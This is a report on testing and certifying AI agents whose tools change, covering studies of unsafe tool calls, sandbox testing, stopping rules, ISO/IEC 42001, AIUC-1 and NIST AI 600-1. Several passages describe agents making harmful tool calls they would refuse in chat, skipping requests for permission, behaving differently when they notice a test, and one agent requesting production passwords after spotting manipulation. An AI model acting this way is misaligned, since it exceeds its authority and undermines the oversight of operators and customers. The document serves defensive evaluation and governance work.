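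The title's claim that text safety "does not transfer" to tool calls goes further than the study's design supports. Cartagena and Teixeira scored the text and the calls in the same run, and never tested the requests in a chat without tools. In four of the six fields, they counted any call to a tool that could read sensitive data as forbidden, even though the model may have fetched the data, recognised the problem and then refused to pass it on, which is less serious than leaking it. The scoring rules also flagged 3.8% of the legitimate runs.

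The study also tested whether blocking forbidden calls discouraged the models from attempting them, and found no detectable effect. With about 252 runs per group, it could reliably detect only differences of at least 10 to 13 points. Those runs included three attempts at each configuration, so the true precision was lower still.

Two studies from October 2026 followed up on these results with smaller open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) added the missing chat condition. When given tools, five models made unsafe calls for between 10% and 52% of the harmful requests they had refused in chat. The wording of the requests also changed, because the tool versions named specific tools. Safety instructions again helped some models much more than others, reducing the rate of unsafe calls from 25% to 3% for Gemma 3 27B but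 only from 63% to 39% for Qwen3-14B.

In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) tested seven models with a tool that fetches web pages. The models also wrote a refusal with 33.6% of the calls they made in response to harmful requests. But training models to refuse in plain text also reduced harmful calls in three of the cases where the models could still use tools normally. Safety in text therefore seems to transfer partly to tool calls, by an amount that depends on the model.

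The same study gives a reason to keep scoring the text. Mistral-7B called the tool for only 7.8% of harmful requests, but gave a harmful answer without calling it for another 59.5%. Counting only tool calls would have made it look like the safest of the seven models.

There is a similar gap in how often agents ask for permission. In *DelegationBench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite chose to ask the user in 47.5% of cases when judging a proposed action, but in 4.2% when it had to do the task with tools. The two versions of the test also differed in format and in how much they revealed, so the tools may not explain the whole gap. Still, the retailer should give its agent a large refund to process and check whether it asks first.

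These percentages are a poor guide to current agents because newer models have replaced most of those studied. The more lasting lesson is to test an agent with the exact instructions it will use in service. Replacing the safety paragraph with the one that encouraged tool use changed GPT-5.2's results by 57 points, and a tool's description can contain the same kind of encouragement.

### Sandbox or live service

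The test should start in a sandbox, an isolated environment with invented customers and a payment system that moves no money. The tester should run attacks there, because a successful one would otherwise pay a real person. The tester should first confirm that the sandbox has no route to outside systems, since a mistake about this led to Anthropic's incidents. Outside access can also make the scores unreliable. When NIST let agents use the internet to install software during a coding test, they could also look up the solutions.

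Simulated tools are cheap and make tests easy to repeat, but they leave out much of what happens in real use. The simulated tools in *Mind the GAP* returned all their data regardless of the model's query. A real payment system may time out after it has already paid, and the agent may try again and pay twice. The retailer can program such faults into a simulation, but only the ones someone thinks of. It should therefore also test the agent with the supplier's actual software, if the supplier offers a test mode.

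The choice of access controls matters as well. In one run, Claude identified an attempt to manipulate it but still requested four production passwords, reasoning that the tools' own access controls would determine whether it could have them. The controls blocked that request. The retailer should record attempted and completed payments separately, so that it can see when an agent keeps attempting payments that the controls block.

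After sandbox testing, the agent can propose refunds for real customers while staff decide on each one. At the 100 refund requests a day assumed earlier, this gives 600 cases in six days. If staff read the proposals carefully, these cases are better evidence about ordinary customers than invented conversations are. They are weaker evidence about how people will behave once they learn that the agent pays refunds without staff approval.

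### How hard to try, and when to stop

Testers should use the agent's normal settings to learn how it will perform, but when looking for harm they should reword attacks, make more attempts and help the agent past trivial failures, such as a badly formatted request. Otherwise the agent may look harmless only because nobody found the right wording. Davidson and colleagues' advice to treat a measured capability as a lower bound applies here too.

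Trying harder to get a good result can make that result misleading if the tester adjusts the agent and the test together. Suppose an engineer sees five wrong refunds, adds an instruction for each and runs the same five messages again. A perfect result then shows only that the agent can handle those messages. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls this kind of reuse one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70% to 80% of the items for adjustments and keeping the rest unseen for the final result. The retailer would need to keep more items unseen to complete its 600 final runs.

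The same guidance warns that models may behave differently when they notice signs of a test, even if they never mention those signs. An order from "Test Customer 14" is one such sign, so the invented data should look ordinary.

The retailer should write down its stopping rule before the first run. Suppose it plans to require 600 runs with no wrong refunds, sees one, and decides to continue to 950 runs, hoping to see no more. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% had a 5% chance of passing the original test. The extension raises that chance to about 7.5%.

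*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. A result is inconclusive when the evidence can't yet distinguish a real decline from chance. A sequential test checks the evidence after each run and stops once it is strong enough, using thresholds that account for the repeated checking. In Bhardwaj's experiments, this cut the number of runs by 78%. The method suits comparisons between old and new tools. But showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.5% takes at least about 600 runs under any stopping rule, because an agent with a 0.5% error rate could too easily complete a shorter series without an error.

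The cost of test runs depends mostly on the agent. Bhardwaj estimates that complex runs with leading models cost $5 to $15 each, but paid $227 for 7,605 simpler ones, or about 3 cents each. The retailer's 600 refund runs and 870 comparison runs would cost about $44 at the lowest price and $22,000 at the highest. The cost for a support agent with four tools is probably much closer to the lower figure, though someone still has to write several hundred realistic conversations.

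### Testing without validated methods

Some critics would object that this precision is misplaced because validated methods for evaluating agents barely exist, and there is good evidence for their view. In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". The July guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the UK and the EU, excludes agent evaluations from its scope, although it describes many of its practices as applicable to them. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* finds no comprehensive framework for handling the variation in agents' behaviour.

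Bad test design can also distort results far more than chance does. *Beyond Task Success* (Koch and Wellbrock, 2026) cites research in which flaws in a benchmark caused relative errors of up to 100% in agents' measured performance. A confidence interval doesn't account for this kind of error. If the retailer's invented customers are all polite and write in full sentences, increasing the number of runs from 600 to 6,000 won't make the test more representative.

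The objection is strongest against general claims, such as "the agent is safe" or "its error rate in service will stay below 0.5%." El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* that static benchmarks and one-off criteria don't suit agents that keep changing. The retailer's result likewise stops applying when the next tool is added, and possibly sooner if customers change how they write.

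A retest can support some narrower claims even if the benchmark hasn't been validated. One wrong refund in the sandbox proves that the agent can make that mistake, whatever the quality of the other tasks. Comparing the old and new tools on the old tasks is also fairly reliable, because a badly worded question or a strict scorer usually affects both results in the same way. A retest that finds no failures is the weakest evidence, because it covers only the situations that someone thought to include, and attackers will keep looking for messages that nobody tried.

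## What ISO/IEC 42001 and certification cover when tools change

So far the retailer has reviewed and tested its agent itself. If it wants an outside check, it can apply for certification against ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), usually called ISO/IEC 42001. The standard requires an organisation to reassess its AI risks after significant changes, but it lets the organisation decide whether a new tool is a significant change. A certificate covers the organisation's management system for AI, not the agent.

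### The standard in the order of an audit

Some secondary sources get the standard's clause numbers wrong, so anyone citing it should check them. For example, Open Security Architecture's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* lists control A.4.2 as an AI system inventory, which would be a natural place to list tools, but the control's real title is "Resource documentation". The numbers below follow ISO's text and Standards Australia's *Information technology* (2024), an identical national edition.

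An auditor starts with the scope. Clause 4.3 requires the organisation to set and document the boundaries of its management system, which may cover only part of the organisation. If the retailer's scope is customer service, it covers the support agent but not a payment agent in the finance department. *AI Agents Are Running in Your Business*, by A-LIGN, an audit firm that sells ISO/IEC 42001 certification, treats an inventory of everything an agent can access as part of the scope statement. Clause 4.3 allows this but doesn't require it, and a scope statement that lists the agent's tools would be out of date as soon as someone connects another.

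For risk planning, Clause 6.1.1 requires the organisation to set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, and to determine its risks according to each AI system's field, intended use and context. Clauses 6.1.2 and 6.1.3 cover risk assessment and risk treatment. Clause 6.1.4 adds an impact assessment, which covers consequences for individuals, groups and society. A review of the refund tool and the browser needs both a risk assessment and an impact assessment, because a wrong refund mainly costs the retailer money, while a leaked address harms the customer.

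A new tool falls under Clause 8.1, on operational control. Clause 6.3, "Planning of changes", concerns changes to the management system, such as a new approval procedure. Clause 8.1 requires the organisation to control planned changes and to review the consequences of unintended ones. It also requires control over relevant products and services from outside, so in principle it covers a supplier that rewrites look_up_order without notice. But the retailer has to notice the rewrite first, and the standard doesn't prescribe hashes, test calls or any other way to detect it.

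The rest of Clause 8 puts the plans into operation, with risk assessment in 8.2, risk treatment in 8.3 and impact assessment in 8.4. A comparison table hosted by NIST uses the same numbers. As paraphrased in Cyberday's *8.2*, a software vendor's guide, the risk assessment clause has the organisation assess AI risks at set intervals, reassess them when someone proposes or makes a significant change, and record the results.

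Clause 9 covers monitoring (9.1), internal audits (9.2) and management reviews (9.3). The organisation decides what to measure, so if the retailer tracks only how many drafts its staff accept, its monitoring may miss a wrong refund. If someone discovers that an engineer connected a tool without approval, Clause 10.2 requires the retailer to correct the problem and deal with its cause.

Annex A lists controls that an organisation can apply to its risks, and Annex B gives guidance on each one under a matching number. Six of these controls matter most for tool changes.

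| Control | Title | Use when a tool changes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.4.2 | Resource documentation | Recording what the agent relies on | Whether every tool and credential needs an entry |
| A.4.4 | Tooling resources | Recording tools used for the AI system | Whether this includes tools the agent itself calls |
| A.6.2.4 | AI system verification and validation | Testing the agent with the new tool | How much to test, and when to repeat it |
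| A.6.2.6 | AI system operation and monitoring | Handling updates | Which updates need approval |
| A.6.2.8 | AI system recording of event logs | Logging tool calls | Whether entries name the baseline in force |
| A.10.3 | Suppliers | Checking outside tool suppliers | Whether suppliers must announce changes |

The guidance for A.4.4 mostly covers the means of building an AI system, such as methods for preparing data and evaluating models, though its title is easy to misread as covering the tools an agent uses. A retailer could document all of these methods without mentioning its refund tool. Resource documentation under A.4.2 fits an agent's tools better, since they are components of the system.

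Under ISO/IEC 42001, an organisation lists the controls it needs in a statement of applicability and justifies leaving out the others. Two certified companies can therefore have quite different controls. A customer who wants to know whether a company logs its agents' actions should ask for this statement as well as the certificate.

The standard's introduction recognises that AI systems can change after deployment, but its example is a system that keeps learning and so behaves differently over time. The retailer's agent has tools that change while its model stays the same, so the case for reassessing it depends on the words "significant changes".

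### What counts as a significant change

Clause 3 of ISO/IEC 42001 defines 26 terms, but not "significant change." Whether this is a serious gap depends on who relies on the standard.

An operator can close the gap by defining "significant change" itself. The retailer could count any tool that moves money, reaches new personal data or acts in a general environment as a significant change. Clause 8 would then require a reassessment of the refund tool, and an auditor could check whether the retailer did it. A-LIGN recommends agreeing on such a classification in advance, much like the review tiers described earlier, and counts a connection to a new system that the agent can act on as a material change. A-LIGN has a commercial interest in presenting the standard as sufficient, but its reading fits the text.

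Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, offers a method for making such definitions precise. It rewrites each requirement as a set of seven items:

κ = ⟨a, x, r, φ, δ, ε, o⟩

For a rule about payment tools, the retailer might fill them in like this:

- a, who acts: any engineer
- x, the type of action: connecting or altering a tool
- r, what it affects: the support agent
- φ, the condition: the tool can move money and has no approved reassessment
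- δ, the decision: refuse
- ε, the evidence to keep: the signed reassessment, or a record of the refusal
- o, the owner: the support team leader

The software that loads the agent's tools could enforce this rule if each tool's record shows whether the tool can move money. Koch and Wellbrock argue that a rule suits automatic enforcement only if software can observe the event, decide the case and intervene in time. The software couldn't enforce an instruction to reassess after significant changes, because it can't decide which changes are significant until someone defines the term.

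Each organisation decides for itself which changes are significant, and a customer can't tell from a certificate which definition applies. Suppose two certified retailers connect the same refund tool. The first counts any new ability to move money as significant, so it repeats its risk and impact assessments, tests the agent and sets a daily limit. The second counts only a new model, a new purpose or a new group of users. Its engineers reason that the agent still helps the same customers with the same kinds of problems, so they record the tool as a routine update. Both retailers have followed their written procedures and could keep their certificates.

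An auditor could challenge the second retailer's decision to skip the reassessment. Clause 6.1.1 ties risks to the intended use, and paying a refund is a different use from drafting a reply. If the retailer's own criteria treat payments without approval as an unacceptable risk, the decision contradicts them. But another auditor might accept the engineers' reasoning, since the standard has no definition to test it against.

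ISO's separate guidance on impact assessment helps only a little. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence (AI) — AI system impact assessment* (ISO/IEC 42005, 2025) covers how and when to carry out assessments, but it sets no requirements for certification. Its final draft has an annex on using it with ISO/IEC 42001. *ISO/IEC 42005:2025*, from the law firm CMS, gives changes in use, data or legal context as examples of significant changes. *What Is ISO 42001 Annex A Control A.5*, from the compliance software company ISMS.online, lists changes in the system's purpose, its complexity or the sensitivity of its data. Neither list mentions tools. The refund tool arguably changes the agent's use, but giving a read-only account write access may change nothing on either list.

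Vague triggers are common elsewhere too. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* calls for an independent audit at least every 12 months and for audits "in response to significant changes or emerging risks". The Council on Criminal Justice's *Appendix H* (2026) is more specific. It requires vendors to carry out a full new assessment if an update changes a system's core functionality, learning processes or decision logic, if the system gets a new use or population, or if it behaves unexpectedly. This gives a reviewer more criteria to check, though the second retailer could still argue that its agent's core function, answering customers, hasn't changed.

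The general trigger is therefore good enough for an operator that wants to govern its agent well, but it gives much weaker protection to a customer who sees only the certificate.

### What an ISO certificate attests

ISO writes the standard but doesn't certify anyone. A certification body audits the organisation and issues the certificate, and an accreditation body checks the certification body. The British Standards Institution (BSI), for example, reports in *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* that three bodies, in the US, the Netherlands and the UK, have accredited it to certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

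ISO/IEC 17021-1 sets the general rules for certification bodies. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that audit AI management systems, including for their auditors' competence. It should make these audits more consistent, but they still don't test agents.

An auditor who chose to look at the refund tool would ask for the retailer's change procedure, its risk assessment and evidence that somebody followed the procedure. The auditor might watch the agent work, but wouldn't normally send it 600 refund requests. The certificate means the management system met the standard within its stated scope. It is evidence that the retailer has a process for catching bad tool changes, but it doesn't show that the agent is safe with its current tools.

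Koch also argues that an organisation can satisfy a governance framework while its agent "still lacks meaningful runtime controls". Koch worked from public summaries of the ISO documents and an invented case, so this is an argument about what the standards require, not a finding about certified companies. It still seems right, because the standard requires the retailer to treat its risks but lets it choose between a limit in the payment system and a sentence in the agent's instructions.

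Certification runs in a three-year cycle. After the initial audit, the certification body carries out a surveillance audit at least once a year and a recertification audit before the certificate expires. Surveillance audits are usually shorter and don't have to cover the whole management system. Between audits, the organisation must tell the certification body about major changes to its management system or the scope of its operations. Adding a tool to an existing agent wouldn't normally count as a major change.

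### A tool added one month after the audit

Suppose the retailer passes its surveillance audit at the start of January, when its agent has three tools.

1. On 1 February, an engineer connects the refund tool. If the retailer's procedure counts this as a significant change, staff update the risk and impact assessments before launch. If it doesn't, someone makes a log entry.
2. Between February and December, the retailer carries out its planned internal audits and management reviews. These could cover the refund tool, but nothing guarantees it.
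3. On 1 January, the next surveillance audit begins. The tool has been in service for eleven months, and this is the first time an outside auditor is due to visit.

At the error rate in the earlier example, wrong refunds would cost 1,000 euros a day, or 334,000 euros over those 334 days if nobody noticed. A retailer would probably notice much sooner, but through its own accounts rather than the certification cycle.

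The next audit may miss the tool as well. If the retailer recorded 200 changes during the year and the auditor picks 10 at random, the chance of picking the refund tool is 5%. Auditors can do better by concentrating on risky changes, but they often rely on the organisation's own classification to find them. If the engineer recorded the refund tool as a routine update, its entry is among those an auditor is least likely to open.

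The certificate stays valid throughout the year, and its text stays accurate, because it describes a management system that may not have changed. More frequent audits would shorten the wait, but they would still examine the retailer's records rather than the agent's behaviour.

### AIUC-1, a certificate for agents

AIUC-1 tries to fill this gap by certifying agents. Its publisher, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is a startup that launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in initial funding and a plan to build insurance, audits and certification for AI agents, according to Fortune (2025).

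AIUC submitted the requirements of the July 2026 release to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, together with AIUC's *Response to Consultation*. Several of them deal directly with tools:

- D003 requires safeguards against unauthorised tool calls. Its main controls restrict the agent to approved functions and MCP servers, check inputs before a call runs, and limit the rate and value of transactions.
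- D004 requires outside experts to test the agent's tool calls at least every three months.
- E004 requires the organisation to document which changes need formal review or approval, name someone accountable for each, and keep evidence of the approvals.
- C002 requires tests before deployment for the changes that need such review.

The submission uses an unauthorised refund as its example. The evidence would include the settings that restrict the agent's tools, the transaction limits, the records of tool calls, and a test that tries to make the agent exceed its authority. The organisation still decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

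Schellman, the first auditing firm that AIUC authorised, describes the certification process in *What is AIUC-1?* (2026). After the parties agree which agents to assess, AIUC looks for gaps and helps the client close them. AIUC then tests the agent against realistic attacks, and an auditor examines the evidence. This usually takes four to eight weeks. AIUC issues the certificate. According to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, the certificate is valid for 12 months if the agent is tested at least every three months.

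In the retailer's timeline, a quarterly test would fall at the start of April, two months after the refund tool went live instead of eleven. Unlike an ISO audit, the test also involves outsiders who try to make the agent misbehave.

A test with more runs reveals more, but D004 sets no minimum number of runs or maximum error rate. If the testers made 100 independent attempts and saw no wrong refund, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 3%, six times the rate in the retailer's example. The test also has to include the new tool to reveal errors in how the agent uses it. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent" and lets the vendor decide which agent, tools and data flows to certify.

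AIUC-1 leaves much the same gap as ISO/IEC 42001 for changes made between tests. E004 requires the organisation to document which changes need review, but new tools don't have to be among them. C002 applies only to the changes on that list. If the retailer leaves new tools off, neither requirement makes it review or test the refund tool before launch. None of the requirements makes a certificate lapse when someone adds a tool, so a buyer should ask the vendor what has changed since the last test.

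Some of the most relevant safeguards in AIUC-1 are optional. It lists monitoring MCP tool definitions for unauthorised changes and human approval for sensitive tool calls as things an organisation may do, not things it should do. E006 requires checks on companies that supply AI models, but its wording doesn't cover the company that runs look_up_order.

AIUC goes further in its advice to the Financial Stability Board than in its own standard. It recommends that financial institutions treat changes to tools, connected systems, credentials, permissions, transaction authority and approval thresholds as possible reasons to reassess an agent. It prefers a targeted reassessment to a full one if the organisation can show which parts of the agent the change didn't affect. If AIUC added this list to E004, its certificate would cover tool changes much more fully.

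### Who sells the certificates

AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zeltser compares this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when companies paid the agencies that rated them. AIUC's founders reply that selling insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they lose money if a certified agent causes damage. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only if AIUC bears enough of the losses, and it is much weaker for harm that no policy covers.

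Another concern is that AIUC helps clients before testing them. ISO/IEC 17021-1 forbids certification bodies from advising clients on the management systems they certify, because they would then be judging their own advice. AIUC-1 separates the audit from the advice, and Schellman stresses that it acts only as an assessor. But AIUC accredits these auditors, whereas independent national bodies accredit ISO/IEC 42001 auditors.

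ISO certification is also subject to commercial pressure, because clients choose and pay their auditors. Some firms profit from both schemes. BSI sells audits for both AIUC-1 and ISO/IEC 42001, and Schellman describes the two as complementary. AIUC discloses its commercial interest and warns that relying on a few assessors or test methods can create false confidence across an industry.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
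|---|---|---|
| What it certifies | The organisation's management system | A particular agent and the controls around it |
| Who writes the standard | International committee | AIUC |
| Who checks the auditors | Independent accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Tests of tool calls | None required by the certification cycle | At least every three months |
| Outside audit | At least once a year | Once a year |
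| Trigger between audits | "Significant changes", as the organisation defines them | Changes that the organisation lists for formal review |
| Next outside check of a tool added one month after the audit | Eleven months later | Two months later |

AIUC-1 gives a buyer more information about an agent's tools, if the report names them. ISO/IEC 42001 is better evidence of whether the company is likely to handle the next change properly. Zeltser advises buyers to check for both and to ask for the results of the latest quarterly test, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

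### What ISO/IEC 42001 would need to add

Four additions would make the standard much more useful for agents whose tools change.

**Tools in the inventory.** Control A.4.2 could require an entry for each tool an agent can call, with its credentials, the data it reaches and its owner. The retailer's baseline already contains all of this. The requirement would add little work for an organisation that already keeps such a record, and an organisation that can't produce one probably can't carry out a sound risk assessment.

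The standard could require each organisation to document its criteria for significant changes, without setting a threshold in euros. Those criteria would have to address new actions, wider credentials, new data, the removal of approval steps, and dangerous combinations of tools. The second retailer would then have to explain in writing why a new ability to pay out money wasn't significant, and its auditor could examine the explanation.

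**Notice from suppliers.** Control A.10.3 could require contracts that oblige suppliers to announce changes to a tool's definition, behaviour or data access before the changes take effect. AIUC includes such obligations in its suggested evidence for high-risk uses. Hashes and test calls would still be needed, since a supplier may forget to announce a change or may not think it worth mentioning. These obligations also wouldn't cover a free MCP server whose developer has no contract with the retailer. For such tools, the standard could require the operator to have its own way of detecting changes.

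An audit report could record the number and date of each baseline the auditor examined. If the auditor examined baseline 14 and the agent now runs on baseline 19, a customer would know to ask about the five revisions since. Putting this information on the certificate itself would be worse, because readers might think the auditor had tested the agent in that configuration.

The first two additions matter most, since an auditor needs both to judge whether the organisation skipped a reassessment it should have made.

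### The case for keeping the standard general

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size and type. A hospital that uses software to read scans may have no agents, so rules about tool permissions would be of little use to it. The standard "avoids specific guidance on management processes" and lets organisations combine it with other frameworks that suit their systems. It also shares its clause structure with ISO's standards for quality and information security, so a company can run one set of internal audits for all three.

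Technical detail also goes out of date quickly. ISO published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, eleven months before the Model Context Protocol appeared. A list of agent components written in 2023 would have missed the main way many agents now get their tools. AIUC-1 can keep up because AIUC revises it often, but this means two certificates issued a few months apart may rest on different requirements. In early 2026, for example, AIUC merged its separate requirement on system change approvals into E004.

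A list of triggers can also make reviewers less careful. If the standard listed new tools and credentials as triggers, some organisations would treat every other change as insignificant, including a supplier's rewording of a tool's description that makes the agent call the tool more often.

These are good reasons to keep the protocol, a refund limit or a number of test runs out of ISO/IEC 42001, but weaker reasons to leave "significant changes" undefined. A requirement to write down criteria for new actions, permissions and data would apply to any technology, and a hospital without agents could meet it with one sentence. The more technical material could go into the guidance in Annex B or into a separate document, like the one ISO already has for impact assessments, ISO/IEC 42005.

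A revision of ISO/IEC 42001 may take some time. The 2023 text is the first edition, and the European standards bodies adopted it "without any modification" in March 2026, according to the European edition. National bodies had until September to follow. Adoption as a European standard doesn't by itself give the text legal effect under the EU AI Act. ISO normally reviews its standards within five years of publication, so this one should be reviewed by the end of 2028. Koch and Wellbrock reviewed five ISO/IEC documents in April 2026, which cover management systems, risk, impact assessment, life cycles and governance. None is specifically about agents.

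Without waiting for the committee, a company that buys a certified vendor's agent can require a tool list, notice of changes and the current baseline number in its contract. The contract can also make a new payment tool grounds for retesting.

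## What NIST AI 600-1 and later NIST documents cover

An operator that wants guidance without an audit can use free documents from NIST. NIST AI 600-1, which covers generative AI, doesn't list a new tool as a reason to reassess an agent, though several of its suggestions could be read as implying that it is one. NIST's newer work covers agents directly, but most of it is still in draft or being planned.

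### Four functions, twelve risks and 212 actions

AI 600-1 builds on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), or AI RMF for short. The framework divides the work of managing AI risks into four functions:

- Govern: set policies and responsibilities, such as who may approve a refund tool.
- Map: work out what the system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: assess and track those risks, for example by counting wrong refunds in a test.
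- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them by setting a limit or switching a tool off.

Each function has categories and subcategories that describe results. The result in Govern 1.6, for example, is that the organisation has a way to keep an inventory of its AI systems.

The framework's profile for generative AI is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as AI 600-1. It defines 12 risks and suggests 212 actions, with 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Each action has an identifier and tags for the risks it addresses. For instance, GV-4.2-003, the third action under Govern 4.2, suggests that organisations include the effects of third-party plugins when they document a system's impact. Its tag is "Value Chain and Component Integration", which covers risks from parts that other companies supply.

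Most of the 12 risks concern the content a model produces, such as false statements, hateful text or leaked personal data. None of the 12 fits a wrong refund well. "Confabulation" covers false content that may mislead users, but an agent can pay the wrong customer without misleading anyone. "Information Security" covers a refund that an attacker obtains through prompt injection, but not one the agent gets wrong without an attack. The retailer can still use the suggested actions, but the risk tags won't help it much in finding the relevant ones.

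### The refund tool under AI 600-1

Suppose an outside payment company supplies the refund tool, and the retailer reviews AI 600-1 before connecting it. These actions are the most relevant to the change.

| Action | What it suggests | Result for the refund tool |
|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-001 | Consider links to other IT systems when setting risk tiers | The new link to the payment system is a reason to raise the agent's tier |
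| GV-1.6-003 | Record items such as the model version and human oversight roles in the inventory | The oversight entry changes, but no item covers the tool, its account or its cap |
| GV-4.2-003 | Include third-party plugins in impact documentation | Applies here, but not to a tool the retailer builds itself |
| GV-6.1-007 | List third parties with access to the organisation's content, and approve providers | The payment company goes on the list if it receives customers' data |
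| GV-6.2-007 | Ask vendors to report serious incidents | The company reports a breach, but not necessarily a rewritten tool |
| MP-4.1-008 | Re-evaluate risks when adapting a model to a new domain | Unclear, since the agent still does customer service |
| MS-2.5-006 | Review guardrails and the reasons for the original approval | The original reasons no longer hold |
| MS-2.7-007 | Have testers attack the system, including by prompt injection | Testers try to obtain refunds, but the action sets no date or number of attempts |
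| MG-3.1-003 | Reassess third-party models put to uses that nobody tested | Applies if paying refunds counts as a new use |
| MG-4.1-002 | Monitor the system after deployment | Catches wrong refunds only if the retailer decides to look for them |

The profile does have explicit triggers for other changes. Five actions call for a new check of a model after fine-tuning (further training that changes its weights). MG-3.1-003 also covers retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system looks up documents and puts their text into the model's context. The retailer's second article search therefore comes closer to an explicit trigger than its refund tool does, even though the retailer's own tiers require only a log entry for the search and a full review for the refund tool.

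The best textual argument for reassessing the refund tool comes from the rest of MG-3.1-003, which covers third-party models deployed for "use cases that were not evaluated in initial testing". If the retailer's model comes from an outside developer, paying refunds seems to be such a use case. MP-4.1-007 supports this reading because it calls for re-evaluating models that an organisation has "fine-tuned or enhanced". Another action uses "enhancement" for retrieval, which doesn't change the model's weights, so connecting a tool could count too. But MG-3.1-003 and MP-4.1-007 both concern models, so an engineer can reply that the model hasn't changed.

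MS-2.5-006 gives that engineer less discretion, because it includes reviewing why the organisation originally considered the whole system safe. The retailer approved its agent because staff send every reply, and that reason doesn't cover a tool that pays customers directly. However, the action suggests only a "regular" review. If the retailer reviews its guardrails every six months, the refund tool could be in service for most of that time before anyone reconsiders the approval.

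Much of the advice on suppliers does not cover the usual kind of tool. GV-6.2-004 suggests continuous monitoring of third-party generative AI systems, but look_up_order is an ordinary database query, and the payment company's software may contain no generative AI either. GV-6.1-005 mentions detecting unauthorised changes, but in a passage about content provenance, which means tracing where content came from. A retailer could follow both suggestions and still not notice that its supplier had rewritten look_up_order.

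The heading of Manage 4.1, on monitoring after deployment, includes "change management", but none of the seven actions under it covers modified tools. They cover matters such as user sentiment, transparency reports and modified datasets. An appendix lists change-management controls among the methods that organisations can carry over from other AI systems, but does not describe them. It also warns that plugins often have inconsistent or insufficient access control, and recommends change records and version histories for people who respond to incidents. These records would help the retailer investigate a wrong refund, but only after it had been paid.

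Two subcategories in the AI RMF itself suit tools better. Map 4.2 concerns risk controls for a system's components, and Measure 2.4 concerns monitoring the system and its components while they are in use. AI 600-1 suggests no actions under either. It tells readers to apply the AI RMF as well, but a retailer that works only from the tables in AI 600-1 will miss both subcategories.

These gaps partly reflect the profile's age and purpose. NIST published it in July 2024, four months before MCP appeared, and restricted it to risks for which there was already evidence. The working group behind it concentrated on governance, content provenance, testing before deployment and incident disclosure. Autonomous agents come up once in the 212 actions, in a list of security concerns. NIST did note that monitoring a system's access to relevant data and tools would improve assessments of chemical, biological,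 radiological and nuclear weapons risks, but it didn't extend this advice to more ordinary harms such as mistaken payments.

AI 600-1 has no trigger for reviewing new tools, but most companies probably already have change control for software, and MP-4.1-003 suggests connecting AI policies to existing software development and IT governance. In a well-run company, the refund tool would then need the same approval as any other new software, which should stop an engineer from adding it without telling anyone. But IT reviewers usually check whether software works and whether its account is secure. They may not consider what the agent could do with a payment tool after reading a stranger's message, and AI 600-1 doesn't prompt them to.

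### What a voluntary document means for a customer

The AI RMF is "intended for voluntary use", according to NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. AI 600-1 comes with no official certificate. Each organisation decides which of the document's actions apply to it, since some suit developers and others suit companies that deploy a model.

A vendor could therefore carry out a dozen of the 212 actions, none of them about tools, and truthfully say it uses AI 600-1. ISO/IEC 42001 at least requires a reassessment after significant changes, though the organisation decides which changes are significant. A customer told that a vendor follows AI 600-1 should ask for the identifiers of the actions it has carried out and evidence of each.

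The customer can also make some of the actions binding by contract. For a support agent, MG-3.1-003 would be a good choice, provided the contract states that any new tool that moves money, sends messages or accesses new personal data counts as an untested use. The clause should also refer to the whole agent, so that the vendor can't avoid a reassessment by arguing that the model hasn't changed.

### Why newer documents say "SI"

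A search for "AI agent" will miss many of NIST's recent publications because the required terminology has changed. On 29 September 2026, the White House announced an executive order on "super intelligence" and an agreement with AI companies (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). According to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, the order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". NIST hasn't altered its older publications, so AI 600-1 keeps its name.

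Other agencies are making the same change. *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) reports that the department now uses the new wording in its emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but has left legal language and historical records unchanged.

NIST's documents now use "superintelligence" in place of "AI" in general, so the term doesn't indicate what a system can do. Researchers usually reserve it for AI that far exceeds human abilities. In NIST's usage, a program that predicts next month's sales could be "predictive SI", and the retailer's support agent would be an "SI agent" with or without the refund tool.

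### The draft successor to the AI RMF

On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 for public comment. The draft succeeds the AI RMF 1.0, and NIST's diagram of it has the same four functions: Govern, Map, Measure and Manage. Companies that have organised their work under these functions should therefore be able to keep that structure.

The draft doesn't withdraw AI 600-1, so operators can keep using the profile while NIST collects comments. But the profile depends on the old framework's numbering. GV-6.1-007, for example, makes sense only while Govern 6.1 covers third-party risks. If the final version 2.0 renumbers or rewrites its subcategories, NIST will have to revise or replace the profile. Until then, a contract that relies on AI 600-1 should name the July 2024 edition and quote the actions in full, so that a later revision doesn't change what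 the parties agreed.

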